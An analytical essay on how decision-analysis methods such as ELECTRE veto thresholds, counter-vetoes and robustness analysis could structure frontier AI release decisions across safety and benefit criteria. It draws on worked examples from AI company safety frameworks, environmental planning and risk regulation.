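In profiles A, B and C, a model can make up for a weak safety score only if its benefit score is at least 70. The model with a cyber score of 60 passed this way, with a benefit score of 90. If its benefit score had been 69, its supporting weight would have been 0.60 and the rule would have allowed only restricted release. The rule therefore allows a limited form of compensation, in which benefit to users can offset a weakness in cyber safeguards.

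The rules are more lenient on weight security, as profile D shows. A model can fall 20 points short on it, offer no benefit, and still qualify for general release, because biology, cyber and alignment together hold exactly 0.70 of the weight. A developer might have chosen this result deliberately or arrived at it by rounding.

A developer who dislikes either result can abandon the weights. Ersek Uyanık describes a more general model, Non-Compensatory Sorting, in which decision-makers list the combinations of criteria that are sufficient. They could require all four safety criteria, or any three that include biology, regardless of benefit. The vetoes would work as before. Some lists cannot be expressed as weights. With four criteria, for example, no set of weights makes the first and second sufficient together, and the third and fourth sufficient together, but every other pair insufficient.

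Some software for smaller AI systems already uses blocking criteria without weights. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. For each test case, the gate returns one of three main decisions: block, manual review or promote. A single failure on a critical measure, such as leaking personal data, blocks the case. A failure on a less serious measure sends the case to a human reviewer, unless the operator has marked that measure as observation-only. Passing the other measures never cancels a failure, so the gate resembles a zero-margin veto with a middle class for human judgement. It tests individual answers and does not assess dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

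### Margins and cliff edges

Under the if-then rule, a cyber score of 69 means refusal and 70 means general release, although few tests of safeguards could reliably distinguish the two. A veto margin makes this cutoff less abrupt. In the worked decision, the outcome doesn't change when the cyber score crosses 70, because the other criteria are strong enough to support the model either way.

But the margin has only moved the sharp cutoff from 70 to 50. A model that scores 49 on cyber gets restricted release, and one that scores 50 gets general release. The cutoff at 70 also returns when a second safety score is weak, because the rule allows only one safety score between 50 and 70. If the cyber score is 60 and the alignment evidence score drops from 75 to 69, the supporting weight falls from 0.75 to 0.55 and the model loses general release.

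Every model that the if-then rule approves for general release also passes the veto rule, and every model that passes the veto rule scores at least 50 on all four safety criteria. The veto rule is therefore more lenient than a floor of 70 and stricter than a floor of 50. A model that scored 55 on every safety criterion would meet the floor of 50 but have almost no support for general release under the veto rule.

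A developer who would accept a score of 50 only as an exception in an otherwise strong model has a reason not to simply write 50 into the policy. Whether the exception is wise depends on the criterion. Good alignment evidence does little to stop a person from misusing a model with weak cyber safeguards, so strength elsewhere may not reduce the danger behind the low score.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for approving generative AI inside companies, sets a minimum acceptable level and a higher threshold at which the company may expand use without extra controls. Between the two, the company may deploy the system only with added review or a narrower scope, and must set a date for reaching the upper threshold. Under this method, the model with a cyber score of 60 would get a conditional release and its developer would have to fix the weakness, whereas the veto rule grants general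 release and requires nothing more.

*EnterpriseVal* also accounts for measurement error. It bases decisions on the cautious end of a confidence interval and requires more samples before a verdict if the interval spans both thresholds. If tests put the model's cyber score between 45 and 75, the developer would have to test further under this approach. MR-Sort would use the midpoint of 60 and allow general release, unless the developer had agreed to enter the lowest plausible score.

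A veto margin lets a model pass with a score below the limit, whereas the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires makes a rule stricter, to allow for tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that fail. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a buffer of this kind in its alert thresholds, which flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. Suppose 50 is the lowest cyber score that the developer could tolerate, and tests may overstate the score by ten points. The veto line then belongs at 60, which leaves a veto margin of 10 points below the limit of 70.

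### Scores after safeguards and raw capability

The if-then rule in the worked decision is only half of a typical if-then commitment. It specifies the safeguards the model must have and assumes the model is capable enough to need them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy with both halves, under which Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

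The veto rule is not always more lenient than a policy of that form. Under such a policy, a model that was poor at hacking would need no special cyber safeguards. But if the developer scored cyber safeguards only by the strength of the model's filters, the same model with no filters might get 10, and the veto rule would forbid any external release.

The developer can avoid this by scoring residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, so that a weak model gets a high score even without filters. Google assesses "inherent" risk, from the model's capabilities alone, before it assesses residual risk. But a single score for residual risk doesn't show why the risk is low. A model might score 80 because it cannot plan a cyberattack, or because it can but its filters usually prevent it from doing so. Someone who steals the second model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards and keep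 the ability. An auditor would need to see both the capability result and the safeguard result behind each score.

Residual risk also depends on who can use the model, and Google's framework lists the scope of deployment as a factor in assessing it. A set of cyber filters that scores 48 when anyone can try to defeat them might score 75 when only vetted security teams have access. The worked decision scores the model once, as if for general release, and lowers the limit to 45 for restricted release because vetting reduces some of the risk. A developer could reasonably score each release option separately, but would then have to apply the same limit to all of them, because using the higher score with the lower limit would count the vetting twice.

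The lowest class, "no external release", has no lower limit, so a model that scores zero on everything still falls into it, and the company remains free to use that model internally. That might be acceptable for biological misuse, if the staff are trustworthy, but it is much less reassuring for a model with poor alignment evidence or badly protected weights. Google requires an acceptable level of residual risk before high-risk internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research and misalignment, but not of models that reach only its misuse thresholds. A sorting rule could do something similar by adding a fourth class, "no internal use", for models that fail to meet a minimum limit.

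### Unresolved cases

An if-then rule refuses both a model that narrowly fails one test and a model that fails all of them. The pessimistic procedure also treats these models alike when it assigns them to the same class. The developer can see the difference by running the optimistic procedure as well. Figueira and colleagues explain that when the two procedures assign an option to different classes, the option is incomparable to every limit between those classes.

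| Model | Pessimistic class | Optimistic class | If-then rule on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 55 on every criterion | Restricted release | Restricted release | Refuses |
| Worked decision, cyber score 48 | Restricted release | General release | Refuses |
| Worked decision, cyber score 20 | No external release | General release | Refuses |

The first model is mediocre throughout, and the limit for general release is better on every criterion, so both procedures assign the model to restricted release. In the second case, the veto prevents the model from outranking the limit. The limit can't outrank the model either, because it is better only on cyber safeguards, which carry 0.25 of the weight. This shows the board that an otherwise strong model has one serious weakness. The board might delay the release until the model gains two more points on cyber safeguards, or decide that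 the weakness justifies the restriction.

The third case shows why the optimistic class must never be binding. Cyber safeguards alone don't carry enough weight to give the limit the majority it needs, so the optimistic procedure assigns general release at a cyber score of 20 and would do the same at zero. A developer could run both procedures to detect conflicts, but the policy should state beforehand that the pessimistic class applies until the board has resolved any conflict. Otherwise anyone who wanted to release the model could cite the optimistic result as the method's recommendation.

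A case can also remain unresolved because the directors disagree about the rule itself. Dias and Clímaco propose that a group agree on ranges for the weights and thresholds, then calculate the best and worst class an option could reach within those ranges. If the two classes are the same, the group can accept the result without agreeing on exact values. Suppose some directors want a veto margin of 15 points and others want 25. With a cyber score of 60, the model qualifies for general release at any margin in that range. With a score of 48, it qualifies only if the margin is at least 22, so the directors would have to settle their disagreement before deciding.

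## Deciding which criteria may block a release

In the worked release decision, the developer let four safety criteria, but not benefit to users, block a release. This choice needs reasons, even though it seems natural, because it has so much influence. In the Finnish forest plan, vetoes on conservation criteria favoured different strategies from vetoes on recreation criteria.

### Reasons for a veto

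Some harms are permanent. Strong sustainability, a position in environmental economics, holds that manufactured goods cannot replace what natural systems provide. da Silva Vieira and colleagues use it to derive a rule for indices of national wellbeing, under which any indicator that crosses its limit caps the score, however good the others are. By the same reasoning, revenue from a model could not make up for an epidemic that the model helped someone start.

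da Silva Vieira and colleagues present the rule as a normative choice, which people who accept substitution between natural and produced capital need not share. Permanence is also too weak a test by itself. A company never recovers a week of lost sales, but that is a poor reason to give sales a veto. The harm must also be grave, and release must destroy a choice that waiting would preserve.

A veto can also help when people cannot agree on how to trade one criterion against another. Munda (2002), in *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation*, a paper on environmental policy, calls values incommensurable when people disagree irreducibly about which common measure should rank the options. To use a weighted sum, people would have to agree on how much user benefit offsets a given loss of protection against biological attack, but to set a veto they need to agree only on the limit.

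Setting that limit is still a judgement. Figueira and colleagues hold that weights and veto thresholds have no "true value" in the decision-maker's mind, and that analysts and decision-makers construct them together. Regulators sometimes construct an exchange rate between harm and benefit instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators estimated the benefit to society that would outweigh the risk of one death, using a ratio from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue could miss large benefits such as advances in basic science.

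The case for a veto is strongest when people bear a risk without sharing the benefit. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and they have no contract with its developer. Munda argues that weighting criteria means weighting groups in society. Under a non-compensatory method, such as Munda's example of ELECTRE's discordance index, a minority can remain influential even if its criterion has a small weight. Some industries already protect particular groups in this way. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

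But a veto protects whoever holds it, including the powerful. Munda helped study a water dispute in the small Sicilian town of Troina. Business as usual came almost last in the multi-criteria ranking, but nearly all the powerful local groups rated it medium or high, and nothing changed. If every group had held a veto, the powerful ones could have used theirs to preserve the impasse.

### The price of one point

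Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a different tradition, in which an analyst elicits a decision-maker's preferences and then looks for the option with the highest utility. From that standpoint, a veto implies strange trade-offs. In the worked decision, a cyber score of 49, one point below 50, blocks general release whatever the benefit. Between 50 and 69, the cyber criterion doesn't count in favor of release but has no further effect, so a drop of 19 points, from 69 to 50, makes no difference.

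Harms just inside their limits can also add up. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer with separate vetoes for several kinds of misuse may need another for their combined risk.

A utility analyst can express grave concern without a veto by requiring a larger gain in benefit to offset the same loss of protection as protection falls. The harmonic mean, one of the formulas that da Silva Vieira and colleagues review, does this. With two equally weighted criteria and a benefit score of 90, an equal gain in benefit offsets a small loss of protection when protection is also at 90. The gain must be four times the loss when protection is at 45 and 81 times the loss when it is at 10.

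Outranking methods address the objection with graded discordance, but the usual formula resolves it only partly. In the landfill example, discordance on groundwater had no effect until site A's score fell below 35, and then eliminated A's credibility within five points. Roy and Słowiński (2007), in *Handling effects of reinforced preference and counter-veto in credibility of outranking*, give a second formula with a much more gradual effect, which multiplies concordance by 1 − d for every criterion.

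| A's groundwater score | Discordance | Credibility, usual formula | Credibility, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 33 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second formula penalizes every point of shortfall beyond 15. Roy and Słowiński caution that a veto may then take effect too early, and recommend starting discordance at a larger shortfall than the preference threshold.

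Even with graded discordance, applying a cutting level makes the outcome change abruptly at a threshold. At a level of 0.7, A would now fail if its shortfall were slightly over 18 points. A weighted sum can also change abruptly, since one more point can change the winner. But under graded discordance, no advantage on the other criteria can offset a full veto.

RUBIS, an outranking method that Figueira and colleagues describe, has a weak veto as well as a full one. If a shortfall lies between the two thresholds, an otherwise well-supported statement becomes "undetermined" instead of false. A developer could refer such cases to its board.

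Two other replies to the utility analyst are stronger. First, a developer can account for benefits when it sets the limit, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, by tolerating more risk from activities with larger expected benefits. Second, a limit set beforehand guards against motivated reasoning, because a company that wants to release a model has strong incentives to find the remaining risk acceptable once the test results are in. A developer could therefore agree that its preferences have no sudden jump and still want a veto, because it doesn't trust itself to apply those preferences under commercial pressure.

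### Capability and risk

A veto can also be attached to the wrong criterion. A model's capabilities, for example, are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get the model, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability thresholds can be too restrictive if companies consider only whether harm is possible, not how likely it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) similarly writes that the potential for misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

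A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A developer might require that a model raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Using the same unit for cyber and biological risks would help the developer divide its safety effort sensibly between them. It would also let the developer choose the cheapest effective safeguard.

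The trouble is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect approach:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to harm.
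3. Use that map to find the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test models against that capability level when making decisions.

They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, an estimate above the limit could oblige the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to veto the release.

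Other industries often use two limits with a band between them. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This principle grew out of a 1974 safety law.

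A release rule could use this structure, with scores between the veto line and the class limit forming a middle band. A developer whose model scored in this band would have to strengthen its safeguards until the cost of further work far exceeded its benefit. Critics of the principle call it vague and say it leads to excessive caution and stifles innovation.

The acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The OECD's workshop summary *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as Koessler and colleagues' paper, records doubts about copying limits from nuclear power and aviation, because AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The summary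 also warns that precise numbers can hide the value judgements behind a limit.

Even with an agreed limit, a poor estimate can make a veto arbitrary. The British band spans a factor of 100, so an estimate in the middle that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction would cover the entire band. With evidence that poor, crossing the limit is a good reason to investigate or temporarily restrict access, but a weak basis for a permanent block.

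### Restraint by one developer

One company's veto may achieve little if other companies have none. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

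Anthropic had cited this collective action problem in February to justify dropping its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company said it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. It also argued that the old policy gave it a bad incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. Any veto that would set a developer back creates the same incentive.

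Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but point out that by dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic gave up a credible signal of danger that might have prompted others to act. They expect a weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and justifies deployment anyway. The promise was already conditional, though. Its first version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund prefer openly dropping the promise to keeping it and relying on the exception.

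Other critics doubt that Anthropic needs to stay in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the effort is serious. Lifland would then try to negotiate an international slowdown and, if the talks failed and China kept racing, resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Restraint by one side could thus be a useful first step even if it would fail as a permanent policy.

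In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. This is a reason to give someone outside the company some of the vetoes.

Anthropic has since chosen to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading developer can evidently tolerate a short delay, but a veto with no end date would be much harder to accept.

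Competition is also a better argument against a veto on misuse than against a veto on alignment. Once a rival has released its model, blocking another over misuse may prevent little harm. But a badly aligned model could cause damage of its own, even if a rival has already released one.

### The baseline for marginal risk

Marginal-risk clauses write this objection into a policy, and their effect depends on which systems count as the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include systems that a company merely expects its competitors to release. If it does, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

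Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1.0% if neither of two companies releases a model, 3.0% if one does, and 3.2% if both do. Each company accepts an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points.

| What a company expects of its rival | Risk if it holds back | Risk if it releases | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points | Hold back |
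| The rival releases | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.2 points | Release |

Each company releases if it expects the other to release, and holds back if it expects restraint. When both release, the risk rises by 2.2 points, although each company counts only 0.2 as its own contribution. The same limit allows both outcomes, so it provides little protection against a race.

Marginal-risk reasoning is much sounder when a rival has already released a comparable model that nobody can recall, because the baseline is then a fact. OpenAI's clause at least requires an actual release. But a rival that offers its model only through its own servers can still withdraw it or add safeguards, so the baseline may soon change.

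### Counter-vetoes

Roy and Słowiński propose a way to soften a veto from within the method. ELECTRE normally ignores the size of an advantage once it exceeds the preference threshold. With a counter-veto, a very large advantage on one criterion weakens the opposition from another. The credibility of the statement that a is at least as good as b becomes:

credibility = C × Δ^(1 − k/n)

C is the concordance, and Δ is the factor by which discordance would normally reduce it. There are n criteria, and k is the number of those criteria on which a's lead exceeds the counter-veto threshold.

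When site A's groundwater score was 33, C was 0.80 and Δ was 0.60, so credibility was 0.48. If A's lead on cost counts as very large, k is 1 and credibility rises to 0.55. Very large leads on two criteria would raise it to 0.62, and on three to just over 0.70, enough for A to outrank B at a cutting level of 0.7. A very large lead on noise would raise credibility as much as one on cost, because k is the number of criteria with such leads, regardless of their weights.

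A counter-veto cannot overturn a full veto. Full discordance makes Δ zero, and zero raised to a positive exponent is still zero. The exponent is always positive because a criterion that opposes A cannot also favour it.

Roy and Słowiński also propose "reinforced preference", which increases a criterion's weight when one option is very far ahead on it. Doubling the weight of cost this way would raise A's credibility from 0.48 to 0.69. Adding a counter-veto on cost would raise it further to 0.73, and A would outrank B. One large saving could then offset most of a serious threat to drinking water, which is the kind of compensation a veto is meant to prevent.

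Marginal-risk clauses and counter-vetoes both relax a block when a further condition holds. A counter-veto requires some merit in the option itself, such as an exceptional benefit to users, whereas a marginal-risk clause depends on what rivals have done. Rivals' actions don't make the model safer or more useful. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination is closer to a counter-veto, because a large benefit can help justify a risk.

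Scoring by marginal risk can also remove a full veto, which a counter-veto cannot do. Suppose a model scores 48 for cyber safeguards in absolute terms, but 85 when the developer counts only the risk it adds beyond that of a rival's release. Entering 85 would remove the veto without anyone approving an exception. It would be safer to enter 48, let the veto apply, and require the board to approve any exception by name. The developer could also set an absolute floor below which no rival's conduct would justify release.

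### Vetoes against delay

Delay is also a release option. In the first release example, general release scored 95 for benefit to users and 10 for protection against biological misuse. Suppose delay scores 10 for benefit and 100 for misuse protection. With a veto threshold of 50 on misuse protection, general release cannot outrank delay, because it scores 90 points lower on that criterion. If benefit has the same veto threshold, delay cannot outrank general release either, because it scores 85 points lower on benefit. The veto would still block delay from outranking general release if misuse protection held 90% of the weight.

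The two vetoes produce a deadlock, but they also favour a compromise. Vetted access scored 60 for benefit and 80 for misuse protection, so it is within 50 points of the best option on both. If it also beats delay on revenue and learning, criteria carrying 70% of the weight support it, and it outranks delay.

If a rule sorts models into release classes, a veto on benefit can only move a less useful model into a more restrictive class. No criterion can block "no external release", because it is the lowest class and has no limit to meet. A developer that wants benefit to count against delay must therefore compare the release options directly with each other.

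The arguments for safety vetoes also support a veto based on the harms of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions losing a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later. If delaying a model also delayed such a cure, the patients who died in the meantime would have suffered irreversible harm, probably without any say in the decision. Amodei nevertheless argues for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

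Release and delay differ mainly in that a developer can end a delay but cannot recall published weights. The harm from delay grows with time, so a six-week delay and an indefinite one should be scored as separate options. A benefit veto would be reasonable against an indefinite delay but hard to justify against a six-week one. The veto should cover public benefit and exclude revenue, or the developer could use it to protect its income. If defenders need the model to fix flaws that criminals already exploit, delay should also score lower on the security criterion, and a separate benefit veto may be unnecessary.

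### Questions to ask about each criterion

A developer could put the following questions to its board, and record the answers, before any model's scores are known.

1. Could any benefit justify the worst possible score? If so, a weight, or a price that rises as the score falls, describes the board's view better than a veto.
2. Could the developer reverse the harm after discovering it? It can correct a faulty answer about tax, but it cannot retrieve stolen weights.
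3. Can the people at risk refuse it? Customers can stop using a product, while strangers cannot opt out of an epidemic.
4. Does the score measure risk, or only an ability that might lead to harm? A high score on a hacking test should start an investigation of safeguards and access before it blocks anything.
5. Could measurement error alone move a model from a comfortable pass to a block? If so, the developer needs better tests or a middle band.
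6. What would a block still prevent if a rival had already released a similar model? The answer may be very little for misuse and a great deal for sabotage by the developer's own model.
7. Would the same argument justify a veto against delay? If it would, the board should either grant that veto or explain the difference.
8. Would the board accept a block if every other criterion favoured release? In the forest plan, even a criterion with almost no weight could sink a strategy. A board that would overrule such a criterion should not give it a veto.

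## Setting the threshold values

A board that has decided which criteria may block a release still has to choose the threshold values. In the landfill example, the planners used an indifference threshold (q) of 5 points, a preference threshold (p) of 15 and a veto threshold (v) of 40, but ELECTRE did not require these values. In the Finnish forest plan, a moderate change in the veto threshold changed the winner.

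Analysts have based threshold values on errors in the data, on how differences affect people, and on decision-makers' judgments of examples. Data errors are a good guide to the indifference and preference thresholds (q and p) but a poor guide to the veto threshold (v).

### Margins of error and effects on people

The simplest way to find q and p is to ask people to judge differences of various sizes. Bouyssou and Roy (1987), in *La notion de seuils de discrimination en analyse multicritère*, suggest starting with a difference that clearly shows a preference and shrinking it until people begin to hesitate, which gives p. Enlarging a negligible difference until they hesitate gives q. The two points often differ. Bouyssou and Roy interpret the zone between them as doubt about whether one option is better at all, rather than as a mild preference for it.

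Roy, Figueira and Almeida-Dias (2012), in *Discriminating thresholds as a tool to cope with imperfect knowledge*, calculate both thresholds from margins of error. An option is clearly better on a criterion if its lowest plausible score is at least as high as the other option's highest plausible score, so p is the sum of the downward and upward margins. Two options count as equal if each score lies within the other's plausible range, so q is the smaller margin. If a groundwater score might be 5 points too low or 10 points too high, q is 5 and p is 15, as in the landfill example.

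The thresholds can also grow with the score. In one example, a difference of €1 million between renovation projects that cost about €15 million means little, while a difference of more than €2 million is significant. For projects that cost about €40 million, the figures are €2 million and €5 million.

Better instruments don't remove all of this uncertainty, because the criterion itself may be vague. Bouyssou and Roy give the example of choosing which Paris metro stations to renovate first. Traffic on the platforms matters, but analysts must decide which days and hours to count, and whether to use averages or peaks. Even a perfect count would depend on those choices, so the thresholds should allow for them.

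Roy and colleagues treat q and p as facts about the evidence, not about anyone's preferences. They argue that if a person were certain to earn €100 from one option and €99 from another, only a very weak preference could explain not choosing the €100, and they did not design q to measure weak preferences.

Rogers and Bruen (1998) disagree in *Choosing realistic values of indifference, preference and veto thresholds*. They argue that thresholds in an environmental assessment must reflect how a difference affects people as well as the error in the scores, and they illustrate their method with highway noise. Suppose noise forecasts for two routes are accurate to within 1 decibel, and residents don't notice a change of less than 3 decibels. The margin-of-error rule sets the preference threshold p at 2 decibels, so a route that is 2.5 decibels quieter counts as strictly better on noise, even though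 residents wouldn't notice the difference.

An analyst could satisfy both sides by scoring annoyance instead of decibels, so that the criterion, rather than the thresholds, accounts for the effect on people. A developer using a hacking test can likewise score either the tasks a model solves or the help it gives an attacker. These measures can differ, since one model may reliably solve ten more tasks than another without giving an attacker any more useful help.

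### Why a veto threshold needs its own justification

Roy and colleagues treat the veto threshold v, like the weights, as a statement of preference. The margin of error can't determine v, because measuring a loss more accurately doesn't make it any more or less serious.

In *Embracing data uncertainty in water decision-making*, Ezbakhe and Pérez-Foguet (2019) used ELECTRE III to rank Spain's 17 regions on 11 criteria for water supply and sewerage, with data from a national survey whose sampling error was about 5%. They set one group of thresholds by judgement and another from the margins of error. In both, they set the veto threshold (v) at twice the preference threshold (p), following an older convention that the ratio of v to p can be constant unless there is a good reason to vary it.

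One criterion is the volume of drinkable water available per person per day, which was 428 litres in Asturias and 220 in Madrid. Madrid's shortfall of 208 litres counts very differently under the two sets of thresholds.

| Source of the thresholds | p (litres) | v (litres) | Discordance for a shortfall of 208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 200 | 400 | 0.04 |
| Margins of error | 32 | 64 | 1 (full veto) |

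The veto threshold v was small because it was twice the preference threshold p, which was small because the survey was precise. A more precise survey would have lowered v further without changing how much water people in Madrid had.

The thresholds set by judgement have the opposite fault of being too high. On all 11 criteria, v exceeds the gap between the best and worst regions, so no criterion could exert a full veto. A developer can catch this mistake by checking each veto threshold against the range of scores it expects. Ezbakhe and Pérez-Foguet conclude that confidence intervals should never replace the judgement of the people involved.

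To set thresholds, earlier studies used a shortcut that divides the range of scores on a criterion by the number of options. This ignores error, and adding an option changes the thresholds for all the others.

### Inferring thresholds from examples

People who can't say what v should be can often say whether one option is at least as good as another. Mousseau and Słowiński proposed using such judgements to infer all the parameters of ELECTRE TRI at once. Their program searches for the values that reproduce the decision-makers' examples by the widest margin. *Inferring Electre's veto-related parameters from outranking examples* (Dias and Mousseau, 2006) explains that this problem is hard to solve because its constraints are non-linear and non-convex. It therefore fixes the weights, the cutting level and the other thresholds, and infers only the vetoes.

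With one veto to find, each example gives a limit on v. If no other criterion reduces the credibility of the statement, the limit is:

limit = p + (shortfall − p) / B, where B = 1 − (1 − C) × cutting level / C

C is the concordance. The veto threshold v must be at least as large as the limit if the decision-makers accept the statement, and smaller than the limit if they reject it.

In the landfill example, C was 0.80, the cutting level was 0.7 and p was 15, so B is 0.825. Suppose the planners don't know what v should be but can judge whether site A is at least as good as site B for three different groundwater scores.

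| A's shortfall on groundwater | Is A at least as good as B? | Consequence for v |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | At least 33.2 |
| 37 | No | Below 41.7 |
| 34 | Yes | At least 38.0 |

The veto threshold v must lie between 38.0 and 41.7. Dias and Mousseau suggest taking the middle of the range, here just under 40. If the planners then said they would also accept a shortfall of 38, v would have to be at least 42.9 and no value would fit all four answers. They would have to withdraw an answer or reconsider something they had fixed, such as the weights.

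Contradictions of this kind can be useful. Dias and Mousseau describe an imaginary lender who sorts companies into four classes of credit risk using five equally weighted criteria. She believes a poor credit history should have some veto power, but is unsure whether poor management should. A veto on credit history alone, at about 40 points, reproduces her verdicts on three companies she knows well.

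She then adds two more companies, and no threshold fits all five. She puts one of the new companies in the top class even though it falls 46 points short of that class's limit on credit history. She had excluded an earlier company that fell only 45 points short and had just as much support from the other criteria. Management can explain the difference, because the excluded company is 35 points short on that criterion and the accepted one only 5.

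With vetoes on both criteria, thresholds of about 47.5 points for credit history and 49.5 for management reproduce all five verdicts. Because discordance is graded, a 35-point shortfall on management is already enough to exclude a company that has only three criteria in its favour. The lender has learned that she cares more about management than she thought. For this reason, Dias and Mousseau recommend repeating the inference as people revise their examples.

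The number of examples a board needs depends on how many parameters it has already set. Suppose its vetoes are all-or-nothing, and it knows that it would accept a cyber score of 70 in an otherwise excellent model and refuse a score of 30. It could consider a score of 50, then keep halving the range that must contain the veto line. Three answers would locate the line to within five points. Four safety criteria would take twelve answers for each class limit, plus a few more to check for contradictions. Inferring the weights and class limits as well would take many more.

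### How three experts chose weights for a quarry

*An extension of ELECTRE III* (Bottero, Ferretti and colleagues, 2014) recorded how a group arrived at its numbers. The study compared five ways of reusing a quarry in northern Italy abandoned since 1975, including a forest, a wetland and a complex of sports facilities and housing. Three experts chose the weights, although the mayor had the final decision.

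Working alone, each expert first ranked six cards, one for each criterion, by importance and inserted blank cards where the gap between two criteria should be wider. The expert then said how many times as important the top criterion was as the bottom one. The specialist in economic evaluation answered seven. On her cards, the top criterion was seven steps above the bottom one, so each step added six-sevenths of the bottom criterion's weight.

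The table gives the resulting weights, as percentages, and those the group agreed on after discussion.

| Criterion | Economic evaluation | Environmental engineering | Landscape ecology | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment costs | 19.3 | 25.9 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Profitability | 22.4 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 25.9 |
| New services | 16.2 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Landscape ecology | 13.0 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
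| Environmental effects | 25.5 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Fit with planning rules | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The experts reached agreement fairly easily. They found they had understood some criteria differently, and the economic specialist persuaded the others that profitability mattered more than investment costs because a profitable project pays those costs back.

The agreed weight for profitability is higher than any of the three experts had given it alone, and the weight for new services is lower. Averaging the three experts' weights would have given profitability about 14%, little more than half the weight the group agreed on after discussion. A developer that collects weights from its directors by questionnaire could make the same mistake.

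Interaction coefficients were much harder to set. They change the combined weight of two criteria when one affects how much the other should count. The experts thought, for instance, that a project with both low costs and good environmental effects deserved extra credit. The two criteria had a combined weight of 46.1, and the analyst asked what that weight should be when both supported the same project. The experts understood the question but had no basis for an answer, so they asked for a range. The analyst suggested 46.1 to 92.2, and they settled on 60. The suggested range may have influenced their choice as much as anything they believed.

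They found a later coefficient even harder, which Bottero and colleagues attributed partly to tiredness, and gave the last one the same value as the one before it. All three said they would have preferred a verbal scale, from "negligible" to "extremely strong".

The analyst also explained vetoes, but the experts saw no reason to set one for any criterion in this case. The study therefore provides evidence about how groups choose weights, but not about how they choose veto thresholds.

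### Robustness analysis

Because the experts had found the coefficients the hardest numbers to choose, Bottero and colleagues tested a wide range of values for them. They also tried the economic specialist's original weights and four other arrangements of the blank cards. The forest came first and the wetland second every time. The only comparison that changed was between an ecological network with footpaths and a basic clean-up of the site. The network usually ranked higher, but with some values the two became incomparable.

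Robustness analysis, which Dias and Clímaco propose for groups that agree only on ranges of values, makes this kind of test systematic. They point out that ordinary sensitivity analysis requires a group to agree on a starting set of numbers, and that changing these one at a time, as is often done, can miss the effect of several changing together.

Their example sorts a company into one of four classes on five criteria. The decision-makers describe the weights only through statements such as "management matters at least as much as the first three criteria together". Across all the weights that fit these statements, the credibility that the company reaches the limit of the top class ranges from 0.063 to 0.682. The cutting level is two-thirds, so the company could be either "good" or "very good". When the decision-makers lower the maximum weight of management, the highest possible credibility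 falls to 0.628, and the company is "good" for all the weights that still fit.

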